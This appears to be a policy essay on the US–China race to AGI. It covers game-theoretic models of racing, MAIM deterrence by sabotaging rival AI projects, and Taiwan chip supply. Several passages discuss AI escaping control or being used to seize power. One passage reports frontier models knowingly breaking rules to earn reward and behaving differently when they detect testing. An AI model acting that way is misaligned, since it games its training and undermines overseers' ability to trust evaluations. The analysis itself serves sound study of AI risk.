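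Patel conceded that a chip is not a nuclear weapon, but argued that it "enables a weapon of a kind", because a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand, and the number depends on how many chips a country has. He cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, which would let American companies find and fix software flaws first. Huang replied that China already has enough chips, energy and researchers to train a model like Mythos. He wants AI developers everywhere to depend on American technology, and thinks export controls push the Chinese towards Huawei. When Patel asked how that dependence would prevent a cyberattack, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

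Both men have money at stake. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Huang sells more chips when AI faces fewer restrictions, while chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Huang has not always avoided nuclear comparisons, either. TechSpot reported that he likened the AI race to the Manhattan Project in an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan.

Uranium is a better comparison for chips than a finished bomb. Patel also mentioned uranium, and Huang dismissed it as "a lousy analogy". Companies trade low-enriched uranium for power stations under government supervision, while much stricter controls apply to the highly enriched kind that can go into weapons. In line with Patel's point about quantity, a similar policy for chips would restrict the huge clusters that train and run frontier models and leave gamers' graphics cards alone.

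### Companies race each other too

Keeping several developers also keeps the commercial race between them. Amodei gives the example of his own company, Anthropic, which runs filters that block help with biological weapons. For some models, the filters account for almost 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by removing its filters, and Amodei admits that no company can solve this problem alone. Quartz took his essay to mean that "nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down".

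Forethought answers that competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's products and publish safety research to look responsible. This probably works better for faults that customers will notice, such as a chatbot inventing facts, than for faults that few of them could detect, such as a secret loyalty.

Regulation could do more, because if every company had to pass the tests that Amodei proposes, none could gain by dropping its filters. But his rules would block only the release of a model. During an intelligence explosion, the most dangerous systems would be in use inside companies before release, and each company would still have a reason to hurry. Forethought suggests that a central body might have to approve the training of much more capable models. This would slow the race at the training stage, but it would also give one body much of the power that supporters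 of private development want to spread out.

### Inviting the state to take over

Amodei wants AI to stay in private hands, but he describes it in terms that governments normally reserve for things they control. He has warned that it may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, as Fortune (2026) reported, and in his June essay he calls it "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". No government lets private companies decide who may have nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that such language strengthens the case for state control, and that Chinese officials may take it as a sign of what the US government intends. It also argues that by withholding its Mythos model as too dangerous, Anthropic accepted the main premise of those who want the state to decide.

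The models would be just as dangerous if executives described them more carefully. A government that learned of an AI able to break into every major operating system would want some control over it, whatever its maker called it. US officials have already pressed OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Amodei can also reply that a strategic technology needs public oversight rather than public ownership. Private companies build American fighter jets and submarines under strict government rules, and a similar arrangement is more likely for AI than outright nationalization, according to the Cairo Review.

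Working closely with the state could still weaken the protection that having several companies is supposed to provide. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, warns that close ties between AI companies and the armed forces could create "a powerful tech-military complex". Companies that need the government's contracts, permits and chips will find it hard to refuse its requests. Competition may even make refusal less effective, since the government can hire another company instead.

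## The case that racing harms even the winner

Supporters of a state-run project and supporters of private developers both want the United States to build AGI first. Other writers think a race could leave the winner worse off than if nobody had raced. Their main reason is that hurried development makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, which would be a disaster for both countries, whichever one built it.

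### A race that both sides can lose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to set out the case for racing. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

These payoffs leave out any disaster that would strike both countries. Suppose that such a disaster would cost each of them L, and that its probability is p if one country races and q if both do. Subtracting the expected loss from each payoff gives this table, with country A's payoff first:

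| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −pL, 4 − pL |
| A races | 4 − pL, −pL | 2 − qL, 2 − qL |

Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back if 3 > 4 − pL, that is, if pL > 1. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races if 2 − qL > −pL, that is, if (q − p)L < 2. So a country has to consider the whole danger it would create if it raced alone, but only the danger it would add if its rival is already racing.

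The next table shows the payoffs when L is 20, five times the original value of winning alone. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Each country still gets 3 if both hold back.

| p | q | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 2 | −2 | −1 | Both hold back, or both race |
| 10% | 25% | 2 | −2 | −3 | Both hold back |
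| 4% | 20% | 3.2 | −0.8 | −2 | One races and the other holds back |
| 4% | 6% | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Both race |

An outcome is stable if neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. When p is 10% and q is 15%, each country does best by copying the other, so both racing and both holding back are stable, and which one results depends on trust. A country gains by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If q rises to 25%, a second racer adds so much danger that a country should stay out even when its rival races, because it loses 2 by staying out and 3 by racing.

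Low values of p are less encouraging. If racing alone is fairly safe but racing together is not, the two countries are in a game of chicken. Each wants to be the only one racing, and might announce an enormous crash programme to convince the other to stay out. If both did this, each would get −2. If the danger is small in either case, the game is the original prisoner's dilemma again.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the original payoffs in a different way. They reduce the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The result is again a game in which each country's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. The reduction for danger doesn't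 produce this result by itself, because with that change alone a country still gets more by racing whatever its rival does. That is partly because they apply the danger only when both countries race, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI.

### How likely must disaster be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, calculates how high the risk must be before two countries could keep an agreement not to build superintelligence. A country that broke the agreement would either win safely or lose control of its AI. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, breaking the agreement stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing control exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

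The harm from losing the race does not affect these thresholds, because a country is not about to lose while its rival keeps the agreement. By this reasoning, several leading developers should favour an agreement. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a similar result with a model in which neither country stops. It assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and that each can either develop it at a normal pace or accelerate by taking less care. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, and the faster country gains (0.5 − x) times the difference in value between first and second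 place. If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2.

Both countries also suffer a loss, c, if either accelerates. If c is less than the gain, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is greater, it is also stable for both to keep a normal pace. But mutual acceleration is always stable in this model, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival has accelerated therefore cannot reduce the danger by keeping a normal pace. In the terms used earlier, q equals p. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries might choose differently if a second racer made disaster more likely.

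They also consider a race with many rounds, in which both countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Even if the prize for accelerating is greater than the danger, the countries can still hold back if steady development earns them enough extra income in the meantime. But that income matters less as AGI becomes more likely in each round. If the chance is 5%, the net gain from accelerating counts for only about a nineteenth as much as the difference in income. At 50%, the two count equally. Forecasters who see about a 50% chance of AGI within the next year or so should therefore expect income from ordinary AI to do little to restrain the race.

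*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a later RAND model to dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. It finds that these dangers too could create conditions for cooperation.

### Why hurrying makes AI harder to control

The case against racing depends on p and q being substantial, and there are several reasons to think a race would raise them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition could reduce safety. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI will work properly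 rather than cause a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety.

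The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when μ is 2, which means the gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | No team knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

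Where a race between two teams is dangerous, halving their enmity nearly halves the danger. Information about the teams' skill usually increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners on safety to stay in front. But when enmity is low and recklessness greatly improves a team's chance of winning, for example, it can be safer for every team to know everyone's skill than for each to know only its own.

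If this is right, spying on a rival's progress could make a race more dangerous, though proof that the rival was not racing would make both countries safer. But the model cannot show whether countries would agree not to race, because every team in it has to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a more practical reason to expect a race to be dangerous. Using a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, they say development is safe only while a developer's most capable AI stays within the range of capabilities the developer knows how to control. Safety research extends that range, and tests show whether the AI is about to leave it. But a developer that cannot stop without falling behind gains little from learning that its next model will be dangerous. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so a race would make that work less useful.

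Supporters of racing reasonably reply that researchers learn to control powerful AI by studying it and can also use it to help with the research, so slowing development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as much time to study and use each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. A race would also encourage developers to assign most of their people and AI systems to making the next model more capable.

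Better technical methods would not remove all the danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, and only one requires an AI with goals its makers did not intend. In the others, someone uses an obedient AI to seize power, a country starts a war to stop its rival, a series of disruptions causes society to collapse, or people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer regain control. Preventing these would require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to create however fast AI improves.

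There is some evidence that developers do not fully control their current models. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems have knowingly broken rules to earn reward in training, and cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. They also note that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, which makes good test results less reassuring. These cases do not show how likely a superintelligence would be to escape control, and Rendall and colleagues accept that this remains uncertain. They quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

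### The Manhattan trap

One can argue against racing without settling how large the risk is. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. It then argues that, if so, racing is extremely dangerous.

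The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, none satisfactory. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might try to hide its progress, but its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

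The belief in a decisive advantage also implies a danger of losing control. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Losing control would also be more likely. To give one country such an advantage, the AI would have to be far ahead of every other country's AI and weapons. Katzke and Futerman think this could happen only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which would leave very little time to develop new methods of control.

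Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of its AGI, it might not remain a democracy. The few people in charge of the AGI would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over foreign powers. Aschenbrenner trusts the Constitution to restrain them, but a race would push the government to build the system quickly and in secret, leaving Congress and the courts little chance to decide how to supervise it.

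This argument works well against people who want to race because they think superintelligence would decide everything. It is weaker against those who, like Chessen and Martell, expect the benefits of AI to arrive gradually as it spreads through the economy. In their view, racing is less dangerous but also offers much less to gain.

Rendall and colleagues also warn of three dangers. Two, war and loss of control, are the same as Katzke and Futerman's. The third is that the United States might lose, perhaps to a rival that its own crash programme had provoked into racing.

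They also describe how a race could lead to war by accident. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Secret cyberattacks could also mislead both sides about their strength, so that each might expect to win. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems.

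### When one country is ahead

Most of these models treat the two countries as equals, although American developers are still ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a leader and a laggard. In its model, a country that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence will escape control. The paper bases that figure on surveys, including one in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

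When the countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything, the formulas give two thresholds. A mutual pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A catastrophe must be about 8.9 times as bad before pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races. Between these thresholds, each country does better to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. With more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, the thresholds drop to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is less likely to bring victory.

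A country with a lead can do better to pause even when its rival will race, a result that does not appear in the simpler models. Suppose that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, and that the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries behave the same way. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38% by racing, so it races. This is what American opponents of a pause fear. Yet in the model the leader still does better to pause, because racing would cut the laggard's chance back to 12% but raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6% to 15%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It disappears if a catastrophe is bad enough to make the laggard pause too.

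The model has a serious weakness as an argument for banning superintelligence, which is how Roussel and colleagues present it. A country that "pauses" in the model can still win the race. If both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so with perfect safety. The results therefore support careful development more directly than a ban. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single player, though they acknowledge that a president who faces an election within four years may not choose what is best for the country in the long run.

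Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, which would make a pause easier to agree on. They point to the statements that leading researchers signed in 2023, the declaration that 28 countries endorsed at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and the safety institutes that followed. But most of this evidence dates from before the Trump administration adopted the language of racing. The writers who agree on these points are also less independent of one another than they seem. Leonard Dung co-wrote three of the papers discussed here, including Roussel's, and two of his co-authors on that paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

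### What if the rival races anyway?

Race advocates can accept most of this mathematics and still want to race. Their strongest point is that restraint works only if both sides practise it. The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them. He says that building AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built an AGI that worked as intended. Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty come from the same fear.

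The post's answer is that neither country would want to break out if the risk were above the threshold, but that is true only while each believes the other will hold back. In both the post's model and the RAND model, a country that expects its rival to race should race too, whatever the risk, unless a second racer makes disaster much more likely, as when q is 25% in the earlier example.

Katzke and Futerman show how a rational government could decide to race despite knowing the danger. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about national survival will go ahead, because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.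 It would hold back if something reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect. In the payoffs they use, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is then worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will do the same. But this threshold depends on the payoffs. In the earlier example, with p at 10% and q at 15%, a country needed more than a one-in-two chance. A government that valued victory more highly, or feared disaster less, would need to be even more confident that its rival would hold back.

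Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race and less likely to believe that an agreement is possible.

The other reply is that the risk is small. In that case, waiting does harm even without a rival, because it delays the benefits AGI might bring, such as cures for diseases and greater wealth for everyone. A race can also start when only one government is unworried. Suppose that, with p at 10% and q at 15%, the United States thinks a disaster would mean a loss of 20, while China thinks it would mean a loss of only 5. China would then race whatever the United States did. American leaders who knew this would also race, even though they thought the danger was serious, because they would expect to lose 1 by racing and 2 by holding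 back.

Opponents of racing therefore need to persuade the less worried side as well as reassure the more worried one. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share its safety research with China, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident. Sharing methods for controlling AI would make a disaster less likely if a race took place, and might signal that the United States did not want to race. But it could also make racing more attractive. If better methods reduced p from 10% to 4% in the earlier example, a country would again gain by racing alone, and a mutual pause would no longer be stable.

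## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that does not trust its rival to hold back might still be able to deter it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the United States and China can each stop the other from gaining a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the project that would produce it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war and expect to survive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

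Their paper predicts that powerful states will sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, whether or not anyone has planned for it. It recommends that governments accept this and agree on rules to stop the sabotage from turning into war.

### Why a bid for superintelligence would provoke attack

Chinese leaders would have reason to stop an American project to build a superintelligence, because China would be at the mercy of the United States if it kept control of the system and in as much danger as everyone else if it lost control. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, that promises would not reassure Chinese leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for example, would be reassured by an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

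Hendrycks and Khoja most fear an "intelligence recursion", or fully automated AI research, because the resulting intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. They think a country attempting this could be committing an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a diagram of how an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence might end. The outcome depends on whether China sabotages the project, whether the project outpaces China, whether the Americans keep control of the recursion, and whether it yields a superintelligence or a superweapon. In the worst ending, the AI escapes control and kills everyone. In the paper's detailed example, nobody sabotages the project, and it outpaces China and stays under control, but it produces no superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still condemns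 the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang judge, without calculating it, that such a project would typically result in extreme escalation.

### From spying to air strikes

The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies find out what a rival's project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
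3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power station that supplies it.
4. Missiles or drones hit the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting at the bottom gives the rival a chance to back down, and the paper suggests that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

Several measures are meant to keep the balance stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and let each other check what the computers were doing. They would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that sabotage stopped working. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this arrangement to hold for "some years", until inspections can largely replace spying and sabotage.

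For the threat to work, each government has to see what the other is doing, and both have to know roughly what would trigger an attack. The sabotage also has to succeed, and the response to it has to stay limited, but critics doubt each of these four conditions.

### Can each side see the other's progress?

Frontier data centres are hard to hide because they are huge and give off a lot of heat. But a satellite picture shows only the building, and a data centre where AIs answer customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one where thousands of AIs are designing their successor.

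Spies could learn more, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax". However, *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its initial training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from stolen documents and overheard conversations.

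*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. To avoid the circularity, the government would have to threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in. Abecassis calls this blackmail and thinks states would resist it.

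Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each mistake more dangerous. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on reporting by CNN, describes a near miss of this kind in spring 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A ship is much easier to check than the contents of a training run, yet the US military quickly prepared to intercept this one by force.

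### Where is the line?

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But developers will approach it gradually. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI already makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and a threat against "fully autonomous" research leaves unclear whether a multiplier of 3 or 10 would bring an attack. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a war. A company could also approach the line unintentionally, since a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too.

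A rival that waits for full automation before acting may also be too late. Abecassis thinks superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, which might not leave enough time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the interval at months to years, but the rival would still need some of that time to notice the change, confirm it and agree on what to do.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar example: NATO countries have no published rule for when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none of them ever would.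 These comparisons are less reassuring than they seem, because two governments could disagree about whether an intelligence recursion had even begun, while a blackout or an intruding aircraft is obvious.

### Would sabotage work?

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved copy. Destroying the hardware is also harder than it sounds. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across sites with different equipment and operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed an attack. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but Abecassis had not yet seen sabotage, or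 even air strikes, stop AI development altogether.

The war with Iran has shown how exposed a single data centre can be. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the attacks forced the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. But those sites were within range of Iran's drones, whereas most American AI infrastructure is an ocean away from China. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither power could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

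Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI work needs chips worth billions of dollars in a few very large buildings, and that protecting those buildings would take time and money away from research. This is true at present, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect it to change if developers learn to train models across many smaller sites or move their computers underground.

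Abecassis concludes that sabotage would only delay a project, which is too small a penalty to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. But a delay could matter a great deal if the race is close. If the American lead is only four to nine months, an attack that delayed American developers by six months could erase most or all of it. The attack would not help China, however, if the United States delayed Chinese developers by as much.

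Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a more basic problem in an earlier essay. A country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it may have little to lose by going ahead. By this reasoning, a government that values dominance at ten times what it would lose if sabotage ruined its project should go ahead unless the sabotage has at least a 91% chance of success.

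Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a threat that fails to deter can be useful. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If it kept going through repeated attacks, it would also prove its intentions were hostile, and other states "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Those steps would presumably be harsher attacks, so if deterrence fails, MAIM relies on the escalation it was supposed to prevent.

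### Would the response stay limited?

The 2018 US nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that Chinese leaders would have to consider this before disabling an American data centre, and might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. If American officials expected them to choose that, the threat of sabotage would not restrain the United States.

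Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, striking first is the policy, and each government would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. In September 2025 they compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison now looks worse for their case, because within six months the United States and Israel were bombing Tehran and Iran was hitting data centres in neighbouring countries. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China has hundreds.

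However, attacks on data centres have become easier to imagine. When Wildeford and Delaney called missile strikes on them "beyond the pale", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that norms adapt, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Iran has struck data centres, and US or Israeli forces reportedly hit one in Tehran (NDTV, *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*).

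In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, urged the US government to rehearse how it might halt a Chinese AGI project and when it should act. The options include preventive strikes on Chinese data centres, which Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, called the most dangerous choice and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French site Developpez.com. Most writing on MAIM casts China as the saboteur because the United States is ahead. Stokes's proposal shows that the leading country might also use force if it feared losing its lead.

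Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then carry out sabotage that set the Americans back at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which makes MAIM a serious possibility but a poor basis for a prediction. The result is sensitive to the inputs, since three estimates of 80% would give about 51% and three of 50% would give less than 13%.

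In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examined three situations in which a state might attack because of AGI. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, and found that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A likely reason is that a country with AGI knows what it is protecting and may have new weapons to protect it with, while a country that is behind would have to act on an uncertain forecast. If the finding is right, MAIM relies on the threat of an attack to stop a rival, which is the less likely of the two. The newsletter Import AI concluded from the paper that teaching leaders how powerful AGI could be might make an attack more likely.

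### Taiwan

China could slow an American project without attacking American soil by cutting off exports from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a powerful state could block this supply for months or years. A blockade would hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones, because US export controls already keep many of the best chips out of China.

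A blockade of Taiwan could also start a war. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan, but Abecassis explains that it tries to deter an invasion with the possibility of military intervention and severe economic penalties. A blockade falls short of an invasion, so each government might misjudge what the other would tolerate.

China would also have to begin a blockade long before superintelligence arrived, when the evidence of danger was weakest, because a blockade would not affect the chips that American companies had already installed. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making more AI chips in the United States, which would eventually make a blockade less useful. But new factories take years to build, and in the meantime Chinese leaders might think they were losing their best chance to stop the Americans.

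Abecassis would replace MAIM with an earlier and more visible red line, such as making advanced chips or gathering huge numbers of them in one place. Either would be easier to monitor than AI research, but a red line at manufacturing would put Taiwan's factories at the centre of the dispute.

A war over Taiwan might also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to AI sites. Delaney thinks attacks on such sites in the United States would seem "less outlandish" once the two countries were fighting.

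### The effect on military control

MAIM offers one argument against military control. A secret project on a military base, of the kind the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed, would be a clear sign of a bid for dominance. A company that sells its models around the world looks less threatening, even if its technology is just as good.

But a government that relied on MAIM would also need more power over its AI companies. If one of them began a fully automated research programme, China might attack the United States in response, so officials would want to know beforehand and be able to forbid it. Delaney observes that private American companies make many of the key decisions about AI, and expects the government to take a more active role if China begins sabotage. The power to forbid research would go further than release authority, because it would cover how a company used a model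 internally. Security officials could decide how far a company's most important research went even if the company remained privately owned.

The main alternatives to MAIM also give the state a larger role. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise propose making AI infrastructure more resilient, and also preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons. Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher option in which the United States would harden its data centres, hide its progress and commit to massive retaliation.

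How much state control this protection requires depends on the threat. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that could protect models from the most capable foreign spies, using proven technology such as data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. A private company could own such a building, but it could not run its own missile defences or threaten China with retaliation, so protection from air strikes would involve the armed forces. Even then, the military would not need to hold the model weights, just as it can defend a power station without operating it. Pressure to take custody of the weights would come from officials who doubted that a company could vet its staff and keep its secrets, and they could act on those doubts more easily once soldiers were already guarding the site.

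MAIM would avoid some of this by leaving data centres vulnerable. Delaney suggests that governments that prefer MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and can disable a project by hacking rather than bombing. That conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping model weights away from terrorists, because a weakness left open for Chinese intelligence could let in others too. Inspectors could let China see the work without such a weakness, but the US government would first need the legal power to send them into private data centres.

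## Is China racing to build AGI?

Much of the disagreement over American strategy is about whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI first. If it is, American restraint could give China a decisive advantage, but if it is not, an American crash programme could prompt China to start racing.

Chinese companies clearly compete with American ones, and several of their leaders want to build AGI. A national race would also require the government to treat AGI as a goal in itself and divert money, chips and engineers from other uses to reach it before the United States. As of December 2026, there is little public evidence of this, though some of the reasons for doubting a national race have weakened during the year.

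### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, is the main proponent of this view. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, traces how the technology industry used the story in Washington. One of the co-authors set out much of the evidence in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

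In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China's leaders had never made AGI a national target and that most of their influential advisers doubted it was imminent. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. In their view, American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

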